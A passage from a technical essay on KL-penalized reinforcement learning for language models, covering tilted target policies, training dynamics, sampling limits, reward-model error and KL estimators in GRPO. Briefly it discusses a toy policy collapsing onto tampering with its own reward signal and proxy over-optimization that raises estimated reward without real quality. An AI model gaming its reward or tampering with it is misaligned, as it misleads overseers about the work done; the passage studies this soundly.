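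C's probability rises from 1% to about 2.3%, falls to about 1.5% while B takes over, and then rises towards 100%. It falls because the remaining probability on A keeps the average reward below 1, so B is still better than average. B is also much more common than C, so its logit rises faster.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyze this mechanism in general. Near a policy that almost always chooses a suboptimal action, even worse actions reinforce that choice and can at first reduce the best action's probability, so escape can be exponentially slow. They multiply each term of the gradient by a gate that depends on the action's advantage and on how improbable it was. They prove that, for tabular policies, this removes the trap and the policy still converges to the optimum. The gate is meant to help the policy reach the best action sooner, not to keep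 it on the tilted path.

### When a penalty restores a common endpoint

Putting the penalty into the objective gives both rules the same endpoint. For the natural gradient, the logits then change at the rate r − β·log(π/π₀), up to a constant. If training starts from some policy ρ, which need not be π₀, the solution is

$$\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}=e^{-\beta t}\,\log\frac{\rho}{\pi_0}+\left(1-e^{-\beta t}\right)\frac{r}{\beta}+\text{constant}.$$

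The influence of the starting policy fades exponentially, leaving the tilt r/β. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves the corresponding result for steps of finite size η, with an error bound on the log-probabilities that is multiplied by 1 − βη at every step. The paper uses an entropy bonus, but replacing the reward r with r + β·log π₀ turns the bonus into the KL penalty.

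When training starts from π₀ itself, the first term is zero, and the policy is a tilt of π₀ at every moment. At time t, its effective penalty weight is β/(1 − e^(−βt)). With β = 0.5, stopping at t = 2 gives an effective weight of about 0.79. Stopping early therefore adds to the regularization from the penalty, and a developer who does both should compare the policy with the target for 0.79, not 0.5.

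This takes longer when the penalty is weaker. The tilt is 63% complete at t = 1/β and 99% complete at t = 4.6/β. At β = 0.001, it doesn't reach 99% until t = 4,600, so a short run produces nearly the same policy with the penalty as without it.

If all logits are finite, the ordinary gradient of J is zero only when r − β·log(π/π₀) is the same for every response. This is the balancing condition that defines π\*, so training cannot settle at any other policy. The penalty's gradient is zero at π₀, so the first step is the same as without the penalty, and the policy may still detour through B. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the ordinary gradient with an entropy bonus converges exponentially, at a guaranteed rate proportional to the smallest probability of any action. That guarantee is acceptable for three responses, but the rate is too slow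 to be useful for language models, where some responses have probabilities like 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

So the route doesn't affect the final policy if the penalty, the reference model and the reward stay fixed, every response keeps a positive probability, and training runs long enough. This result also depends on the complete table and exact gradients assumed here.

### Several rewards in succession

Developers often train a model in stages, for instance first for helpfulness and then for safety. Whether the order matters depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference in the second stage.

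Suppose the first stage, with reward r₁ and penalty weight β₁, reaches its optimum, π₀·exp(r₁/β₁)/Z. If that policy becomes the reference model for a second stage with r₂ and β₂, the second optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_0\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right).$$

The tilts add, so reversing the order gives the same result. If the reference model remains π₀, the second optimum is π₀·exp(r₂/β₂)/Z, which does not depend on the first reward. The first stage then affects only where the second stage starts.

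In the example, suppose the first reward is the usual 0, 1 and 2, and a second reward gives A and B one point each and C nothing, perhaps because a fact-checker found a mistake in C. Both stages use β = 0.5.

| Reference in the second stage | Optimum for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| The policy from the first stage | 0.55, 0.41, 0.05 |
| π₀ throughout | 0.91, 0.09, 0.001 |
| π₀ throughout, rewards in reverse order | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 |

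With π₀ as the fixed reference, the last reward determines the target, as it did each time Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model.

A second stage that stops early lies between these cases. Under the penalized natural gradient, a fraction e^(−βt) of the first tilt remains at time t. At t = 2, this is 37% for β = 0.5 and 98% for β = 0.01. In the second case, the second reward has also been added with a multiplier of 1.98. A short stage with a weak penalty therefore combines the rewards almost as if the reference model had moved, even though the formula for its optimum contains only the second reward.

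Moving the reference to the newly trained policy after each stage, while keeping the same reward, counts the same evidence again, so k complete stages give the optimum for β/k. Ten stages at β = 1 may each seem cautious, but together they give the optimum for β = 0.1, which almost always answers C. If the reference keeps moving, the policy gets ever closer to always giving a highest-reward answer.

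The natural gradient is the extreme case of this. An update of size η multiplies the current policy by exp(η·r), which gives the exact optimum for a KL penalty of weight 1/η measured from the current policy. Natural-gradient training on reward alone is therefore equivalent to KL-penalized training that resets the reference model at every step. This penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes.

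### An update that runs out

Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, object that ordinary reinforcement learning can keep updating a policy without limit on one kind of reward. If pizza earns a reward of 10 and cookies earn 11, training on reward alone keeps raising the logit for cookies until the policy chooses nothing else. They would prefer that a fixed reward move the policy a fixed distance.

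Their proposal, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts a baseline that estimates the reward for the action taken, instead of the average reward in the current situation. Suppose these estimates start at zero and jump to the observed reward after one try. The first time the policy chooses cookies, their logit rises by 11. The estimate is now 11, so choosing cookies again produces no update. Once the policy has tried both foods, their logits have risen by 10 and 11. If the two were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now 27% and 73%.

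From any other starting policy π₀, the same rule gives π₀·exp(r), rescaled to sum to 1. This is π\* with β = 1, reached without a penalty or early stopping. If each estimate moves only a fraction α of the way to the observed reward, the updates to a logit add up to r/α, so α takes the place of β. Turner and Einhorn note that this learning rate should control the total amount of reinforcement.

The method depends on the scale of the rewards just as π\* does. One example applies it to a choice between pizza, with a reward of 10, and tampering with one's own reward signal, with a reward of 100, and puts the final probability of pizza at about 0.02%. But under the method's formula, the gap of 90 makes pizza about e⁹⁰ times less likely than tampering, even if both start out equally likely, so in practice the policy collapses onto tampering.

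Einhorn tested the idea on a three-layer transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which alternates between cooperating and defecting. With ACTDE, the model didn't settle on a pure strategy, but the results varied between trials. It usually began by alternating, then drifted slowly towards either the predicted mixture or equal probabilities. A trial with different payoffs made equal probabilities seem more likely, which would mean the model was gradually losing what the reward had taught it. A planned comparison on text adventures failed because the models never learned to play.

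In Turner's analysis, the baseline swings up and down as the learner tries different actions, and each swing adds to the better action's logit. One commenter replied that such swings don't cause collapse and blamed the learning rate of the value estimate instead. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. The commenter seems right about the general cause, since the natural gradient with an exact baseline also raises logits without limit. ACTDE is different because its baseline varies between actions. Unlike a baseline that is equal for all actions, it doesn't cancel out of the average update, so it changes where training ends.

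Others asked why anyone would want a mixture at all. Suppose shelving a box earns a reward of 0.1 and possibly injuring a co-worker earns −10. We would want the model never to choose the second action, but if both start out equally likely, ACTDE would still leave it with a probability of about 1 in 24,000. Turner replied to a similar objection that reward shouldn't be read as a statement of what is best. He argued that reward shapes the decision-making inside the model, and that a line of reasoning doesn't need endless reinforcement to be learned.

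That reply comes from a broader argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner claims there that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also claims that we shouldn't read a reward function as a ranking of outcomes, and that its actual effect is to strengthen some of the computations that preceded the reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection from the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

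All of this is consistent with the formula for π\*, because a policy can give highly rewarded responses a high probability without having any concept of reward. In the table, reward as a series of updates and reward as an objective describe the same process. The natural gradient adds r to the logits at a constant rate, and the resulting policy at each moment maximizes average reward minus a penalty. Turner's point matters more for a neural network, where one update also changes the model's behavior on other prompts in ways the reward doesn't determine.

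### Fast rewards and slow rewards

The policy a short run produces depends on both the target and how quickly training moves. Under the natural gradient, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. At the start of the A, B, C example, that rate is 0.118, compared with 0.017 under the ordinary gradient. The rate under the ordinary gradient can never exceed the variance.

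Training can be very slow even when the target strongly favors the correct answer. Suppose π₀ gives the only correct answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else. At β = 0.05, π\* gives it a probability of 99.8%. The natural gradient on reward alone brings it to 50% at t ≈ 14. If the table has one logit for the correct answer and one for all others together, the ordinary gradient needs t ≈ 500,000 to reach 50%. For most of that time the policy would barely appear to change, even with exact gradients. A learner that relies on samples may never sample the correct answer.

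*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for networks that generate one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but not a tabular policy. The proof shows that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to generate, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly.

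A reward model can therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training slow, if its scores for likely responses are close together. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for six epochs with a policy-gradient method. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgment, and compared training with it to training with five learned reward models and with a compressed version of it that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. They first put all the reward models on a common scale, so that the variance reflected separation between likely responses and not just the units.

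After one epoch, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.76 and −0.28 with the same increases. The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training directly on the true reward was less effective than training on one of its imperfect substitutes. The substitutes' advantage shrank with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could then fall.

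When there is a penalty, compressing the scores also brings π\* closer to π₀, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect on training speed from the effect on the optimum, although the theorem does. The practical warning is sound, because developers commonly stop after a few epochs, and a comparison of two reward models at that point may mainly show which one trains faster. Which one trains faster can also depend on the starting model, since the variance depends on which responses that model is likely to write. When Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with publicly available reward models and several language models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

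They mention the natural gradient as a theoretical solution but consider it impractical at this scale. It requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, that matrix has about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries.

### Penalties and early stopping compared

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early comparison of the two methods, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3-style policies against the proxies with PPO. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose and then fell.

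Every KL penalty weight gave this same curve of gold reward against divergence from the starting policy. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the curve. They concluded that the penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping would, but warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Another of their findings shows that this wasn't the equivalence between stopping time and penalty weight, despite the resemblance. The penalty increased the *proxy* reward at a given divergence. A policy tilted by the proxy reward has the highest average proxy reward possible at its divergence. The unpenalized policies had less than the penalized ones at the same divergence, so they can't have been on the tilted path. The ordinary gradient's detour in the A, B, C example also gives less reward than the tilted policy at the same divergence. Some trained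 models do stay close to π₀ without a penalty, but they aren't necessarily tilts.

They also found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also grows quadratically on the natural-gradient path with Gaussian rewards, where it is σ²t²/2, but any policy that moves steadily in one direction would show this pattern at first. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This is further evidence that PPO took an inefficient route.

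Gao and colleagues point out that even in the runs without an explicit penalty, PPO implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent version of the policy. Because that reference moves during training, the implicit penalty slows the policy down without fixing an endpoint. Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

Hubinger and colleagues took these results as a sign that it may not matter much in practice whether the restraint is explicit or implicit. But they didn't believe that the Bayesian result of Korbak and colleagues holds for early stopping, and they noted that the difference in proxy reward means the penalty produces a different policy. They were right to doubt the result for PPO, but Müller and Cayci's theorem shows that it does hold for early stopping along the natural gradient.

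*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far a policy should move, given the data behind its reward model. Assuming independent Gaussian rewards, it proves that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of either the allowed divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain, and it held for both best-of-n sampling and direct tilting. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. On the natural-gradient path with Gaussian rewards, reaching the doubled divergence means training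 for about 40% longer.

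## What does learning from a finite number of samples change?

With exact gradients, every step slightly raises the probability of a correct answer, even one that the model gives only once in a million responses. A real run trains only on the responses it samples, and its reward is often estimated from a limited number of human comparisons. Sampling too few responses can keep the run from reaching π\*, whereas collecting too few comparisons changes π\* itself, because the formula then contains the wrong reward.

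### An answer that never comes up

In the earlier example, the only correct answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under π₀ and a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0. At β = 0.05, the correct answer has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰ ≈ 485 and all the others together have a weight of about 1, so π\* answers correctly 99.8% of the time.

Now let a run spend 1,000 batches of 64 responses on this prompt. If the policy stays at π₀, the chance that the 64,000 draws include the correct answer is

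$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{64{,}000}\approx 6\%.$$

In the other 94% of such runs, every response earns 0 and every advantage is zero. The KL penalty gives no push either, because its gradient is zero at π₀. So the policy does stay at π₀, where J is 10⁻⁶, although the maximum is about 0.31. Nothing in the rewards distinguishes this prompt from an impossible one. A 95% chance of a first success takes about 3 million draws. (Training on other prompts may raise the answer's probability in the meantime, which this calculation ignores.)

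Learning from a finite number of samples also depends on coverage, the extent to which the sampling distribution gives usable probability to the responses the target favours. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest value of π\*(y)/π₀(y), which is about 998,000 here. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm in their framework must sample roughly that many responses, even if it is allowed to sample from policies other than π₀.

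The bound applies to how many responses an algorithm samples, not how many it scores. Foster and colleagues study policies that tilt π₀ by a weighted sum of known features. For these policies, an algorithm can need only a modest number of rewards however poor the coverage is, because each reward also gives information about responses with similar features. The algorithm must still sample to find the responses worth scoring.

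A learner can need far fewer samples if it can judge a response before it is complete. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 1/2 has a total probability of about one in a million, so sampling it whole takes about a million draws on average. A learner that could tell after each token whether it was on the right track would need about two draws per token, or 40 in all. Under extra assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind that depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. Needing a million draws is realistic for problems where a partial answer gives no hint of whether it is on the right track.

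### Reweighting samples from the reference model

One can approximate π\* without training by drawing responses from π₀, weighting each by exp(r/β), and picking one at random in proportion to its weight. This is a form of importance sampling, and the distribution of the picked response approaches π\* as the number of draws grows.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that "enough" is about exp(KL(π\*‖π₀)). With far fewer draws the estimates fail, and with far more they are accurate. For the rare answer, the divergence is 13.77, which gives about 960,000 draws. If rewards under π₀ are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the divergence is 1/(2β²):

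| β | Draws needed, by the KL rule | Draws needed, by the variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | 9 million |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Halving β raises the number of draws needed to its fourth power. The KL rule is approximate, and at β = 0.25 the threshold is spread over a factor of about e⁴ ≈ 55 in either direction. The older rule, shown in the last column, overestimates the number of draws needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few enormous weights dominate the variance, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the largest ones.

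A sample may be too small without any visible sign of it. If 64,000 draws all miss the correct answer, their weights are equal, just as they would be if π₀ matched the target perfectly. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging convergence by the variance computed from the same sample.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let u be the fraction of π₀'s responses that score below a given response y, and suppose there are no ties. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of y by N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. This factor equals N·exp((N−1)·log u), so best-of-N is an exponential tilt of π₀, with log u as the reward and 1/(N−1) as the penalty weight.

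This also gives the divergence. Under the best-of-N distribution the average of log u is −1/N, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+(N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 16 the cost is 1.84, and for N = 8,192 it is only 8.01.

The factor depends on how responses rank and ignores the sizes of the gaps between their rewards, so it usually differs from exp(r/β). In the A, B, C example, compare best-of-16 with the tilted policy that has the same average reward:

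| Policy | A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.19, 0.67, 0.15 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Tilt with β ≈ 0.46 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.19 |

Best-of-16 mostly answers B, which no tilt by the actual reward does. (Ties between equal rewards are why its KL is below 1.84.)

For a single draw from a continuous distribution, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the two methods agree exactly only if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u. They also prove a result for long responses, assuming limited memory and local rewards, as in their backward calculation. If N = exp(mδ) for a response of m tokens, and the tilted policy has a divergence of mδ from π₀, then the KL divergence per token between the two distributions goes to zero as m grows.

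A total divergence that grows like √m would satisfy the theorem, even though the two distributions would be drifting apart as whole responses. The required N also grows exponentially with length. With δ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 for 100 tokens and 5 × 10²¹ for 500. Best-of-N also has the coverage problem. A million draws include the one-in-a-million answer 63% of the time, and matching the target's 99.8% takes about 6.2 million.

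### Pruning partial responses

Sequential Monte Carlo, the technique behind *Agentic Monte Carlo*, resamples partial responses in proportion to their weights, so it does not have to finish every bad one. The correct weight for a partial response s is proportional to exp(V(s)/β), where V is the soft value.

In the version of the A, B, C example where B and C share a first word, that word has a weight of 12.11 at β = 0.5, and the first word of A has a weight of 1. If two of 20 partial responses start with the shared word, resampling raises that number to between 11 and 12 on average. One in ten of those continues to C, so the expected number of Cs rises from 0.2 to about 1.15. Final weights correct for the resampling, and the weighted sample converges to π\* as the number of responses grows.

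That guarantee assumes correct soft values, which also have to be learned from samples. *Agentic Monte Carlo* trains its value network on completed runs of π₀, using the sum of later rewards as the label. This is simpler than estimating the average of exp(r/β), but it undervalues prefixes that occasionally lead to very high rewards. If none of the training runs succeeded, the network would learn a value of zero everywhere, and pruning would be no better than chance.

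On-policy training has an advantage over all these methods because its sampling distribution moves with the policy. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1, going from π₀ to the target for β = 0.25 in one step takes about 3,000 draws. Eight equal tilts, each starting from the previous policy, reach the same target. Each tilt has a divergence of only 0.125, so a few draws are enough to estimate the next one. The drawback is that chance variation in the early draws influences all the later data.

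### How early luck compounds

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* isolates this effect in a system with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. The policy is a table of logits, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, the policy ended up favouring a single one in all five runs. It was the first output in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. When the correct outputs' starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, the policy ended up favouring the initially most likely one in every run.

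Exact gradients would have kept the three outputs equally likely, by symmetry. A group of eight samples can't divide evenly among three outputs, so sampling makes their probabilities unequal, and on-policy training then reinforces whichever output has become more likely.

Without a penalty, each of these endpoints is optimal. With a penalty, π\* would keep the three equally likely, but the pull back towards it can be weak. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under π₀, but training has drifted to a 10 to 1 ratio between them. The penalty then gives the rarer answer a reward advantage of β·log 10, which is 0.23 at β = 0.1 and 0.0023 at β = 0.001. In a short run, a few lucky draws easily outweigh the smaller advantage.

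Recovery from the collapse is possible even when an answer's probability is far below one over the group size, so the paper's description of it as irreversible is slightly too strong. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 0.001 still appears about once in 125 groups, though few runs are long enough to make recovery reliable.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a related feedback loop in which the majority vote among the policy's own answers sets the reward. Its simulations start from exactly balanced preferences, so only sampling noise can cause a collapse. The reward changes with the policy, and there is no fixed π\* for the policy to return to.

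Language models lose many of their alternative solutions during training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the different ways a model solves a problem and finds fewer after training in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. These counts can't show how much of the loss comes from sampling noise and how much from the drift that Sinha and colleagues derived for exact gradients, but both probably contribute.

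By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the random seed hardly matters. At four learning rates low enough for stable training, three seeds gave nearly indistinguishable reward and validation curves over 500 steps. The two findings are compatible because two runs can earn the same average reward while favouring different correct answers.

### Plateaus that the target doesn't predict

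Reasoning models often improve quickly and then stop. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this premature convergence if a different algorithm could have improved the same model further with the same data. They define the target's sharpness κ as the reward gap between a correct and an incorrect response, divided by β, so the target π\* multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^κ.

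They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics at three settings:

| Reward gap | β | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

Runs with a larger κ plateaued earlier, and runs with a smaller κ were slower and ended with lower accuracy. The target can't account for these differences, because even κ = 200 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 10⁸⁷. At all three settings, π\* is practically always correct on any problem that π₀ solves once in 10⁸⁰ tries. Changing the reward gap also changes the size of the updates, and Jia and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate κ as the cause.

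Two runs also tested the common explanation that policies stop learning because their outputs become too uniform. Each had an entropy bonus in either the loss or the reward for the first 500 steps, then continued without it for another 500. The bonus raised entropy while it lasted, but neither run reached a better plateau than the baseline.

Their own remedy changes how much a success counts. If k of the G responses in a group are correct, each gets a reward of 1/k, so the group's total is always 1. On average, ignoring clipping, this follows the gradient of a function of x, the policy's probability of being correct, with slope

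$$f'(x)=\frac{1-(1-x)^{G-1}}{x}.$$

With groups of eight, the slope f′(x) is 7 when success is very rare, about 2 at x = 0.5 and 1 when success is certain. Training therefore gives more weight to success on problems the model rarely solves than on those it already solves. With a KL penalty, the optimum is still a tilt of π₀, with f′(x) replacing the reward of 1, so equally correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had under π₀.

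Reward budgeting raised the average score of GRPO on five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5% with the KL penalty, and from 60.3% to 65.7% without it. Some of the test sets are small (ten percentage points on AIME24 is three problems), but the average also rose for all five other baselines. Because the method skips groups in which every response is wrong, it can't help a run find the one-in-a-million answer, but it makes better use of a rare success once the run has found one.

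### Tilting by an estimated reward

In RLHF, the reward itself comes from a finite sample. Write the estimated reward as r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. The estimated target is then

$$\pi_0\,\exp\left(\frac{r+e}{\beta}\right)\ \propto\ \pi^*\,\exp\left(\frac{e}{\beta}\right).$$

At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.3 multiplies its probability relative to a correctly rated response by about 20. Errors that average to zero under π₀ no longer average to zero after tilting, because tilting gives overrated responses more weight. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3 and independent of the true reward, the average error under the tilted policy is 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9.

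Those independent errors leave the distribution of true reward the same as under π\*, because the exponential factors for true reward and error act separately. In this example, they add 4.5 units of divergence by shifting the policy toward responses with high error, which doesn't improve true reward. The harm is greater when the reward model overrates bad responses in particular.

A single comparison can produce such an error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the usual model of preferences, the third response wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best fit to the data makes its reward infinitely higher than the first one's, and the policy always chooses the third response, whatever the value of β. Their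 remedy gradually replaces the yes/no labels with the reward model's probabilities, so that a pair with few comparisons has little influence.

The choice of which responses to label also matters. For their example of rare bad responses that a faulty reward overrates, Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many labels it takes to find the errors if each label corrects the reward only for the labeled response. Suppose there are 100 such responses with a combined probability of 1% under π₀. According to their theorem, after 7,000 labels on samples from π₀, there is a 95% chance that about a dozen or more errors remain, and strong tilting will make those responses much more likely. They propose instead sampling responses in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible reward would give them after tilting. With about 1,500 labels chosen this way, there is a 95% chance of correcting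 all 100.

### How quickly more comparisons help

The loss in J is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. Statistical errors usually shrink like 1/√n with n comparisons, so their variance shrinks like 1/n, and the loss should too. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues with proving a bound of this form in 2024. A hundred times as much data then reduces the loss to a hundredth, rather than to a tenth as it would if the loss were proportional to the error.

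Such bounds also contain a coverage constant, which can be extremely large. The simplest assumption limits π(y)/π₀(y) for every possible policy, so no response may be very rare under π₀. A milder version limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π₀. Even if that divergence is 10, the constant can still exceed 10⁹⁸, because a policy within it can give a 4% probability to a response that π₀ produces once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. For language models, the rate of 1/n is therefore more informative than the value of the bound.

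Aouad and colleagues prove their limit on the gain from M comparisons by counting responses. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and in their model the data carry no information about any others. Learning can therefore do no better than picking the highest of about 2M Gaussian rewards, which limits the gain to σ·√(2·log(1+2M)) if every response suits every prompt. The limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000.

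To test the predicted shape, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and applied the weights exp(r/β) to each pool, using reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons. The close fit of √(log M) mentioned earlier was for noiseless labels. When noise changed a third of the labels, √(log M) fitted somewhat less closely, and plain log M fitted marginally better for the smallest reward model. The evidence is therefore strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root.

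The experiment reweights pools of 8,192 samples and doesn't train a network. The KL divergence of a reweighted pool from equal weights can't exceed log 8,192 ≈ 9.0 nats, and as β approaches zero, the reweighting approaches best-of-8,192 sampling. A pool of this size would contain the one-in-a-million answer less than 1% of the time.

### Errors with heavy tails

A bad enough error in the estimated reward can leave the objective without an optimum. This happens if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, meaning that the probability of very high rewards falls more slowly than any exponential. Then Z, the average of exp(r/β) under π₀, is infinite for every β, and π\* doesn't exist.

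Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error in the estimated reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the estimated reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under π₀, so it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward but requires a divergence of only about 0.00015. The policy behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its true quality need not improve. With an exponential tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10.

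They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under π\* grows without limit as β goes to zero. This is reassuring, but the independence assumption is doubtful, as they acknowledge, because reward models tend to make particular kinds of mistakes.

The tested reward models look light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to Gaussian. Using the best token sequence found in a search for unusually high scores 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13. Any reward with a fixed upper limit, such as the 0 or 1 from an automatic checker, also rules out the extreme case.

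Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist, but training would still have to find one. In the example above, that would require sampling a response that π₀ produces once in a trillion draws. Limited sampling misses rare overrated responses just as it misses rare correct ones, at least until on-policy training has made them more likely.

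## Do the algorithms in use have this target as their fixed point?

Even with unlimited samples and time, and a table that can represent any policy, training settles at π\* only if π\* is a fixed point of the update rule, meaning a policy that the rule leaves unchanged on average. The gradient of J is zero only at π\*, as long as every response keeps some probability. But training code does not always compute the gradient of J. Standard GRPO's update differs from it in the KL penalty and in the normalization of rewards, and each difference moves the fixed point.

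### Estimating the penalty and differentiating it

Code has to estimate KL(π_θ‖π₀) from the responses it samples. Write x for π₀(y)/π_θ(y), the probability of a sampled response under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. The two common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log x,\qquad K_3=x-1-\log x.$$

The average of x under π_θ is the sum of π₀ over all responses, which is 1. The extra x − 1 in K3 averages to zero, so both estimators have the right average. For the policy (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) in the A, B, C example, K1 is −0.25, 0.80 and 2.30 for the three responses, and K3 is 0.03, 0.25 and 1.40. Both average 0.21, but the standard deviation is 0.81 for K1 and 0.41 for K3. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites K3's lower variance and the fact that it is never negative as reasons to prefer it. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, OpenAI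 used K1 for InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used K3 for DeepSeekMath, the model with which it introduced GRPO.

A good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. For any estimator k, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla k].$$

The first term arises because changing the weights changes which responses the policy samples, and the second because it also changes the estimate for a given response. Subtracting k from the reward produces only the first term. Adding k to the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the random draw.

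With K1 in the loss, the second term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla K_1]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The penalty then has no effect on average for any β and only adds noise. For the same reason, the term that K1 in the reward leaves out is zero, so K1 in the reward is correct.

With K3 in the loss, which is GRPO's choice, each sample contributes (1 − x)∇log π_θ. The 1 averages out as before, and the rest is

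$$-\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call its regularizing effect incidental. Multiplying x − 1 by any number λ would leave the average of the estimate unchanged but make the gradient λ times as large.

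They confirmed the consequence in small tabular problems where they could compute π\*. With the correct gradient, the policy approached π\*, and larger samples brought it closer. With K3 in the loss, it converged to the optimum for a forward-KL penalty. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.5, that optimum gives C a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.26. A third estimator, K2, is half the square of log x. It is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it in the loss gives the right gradient.

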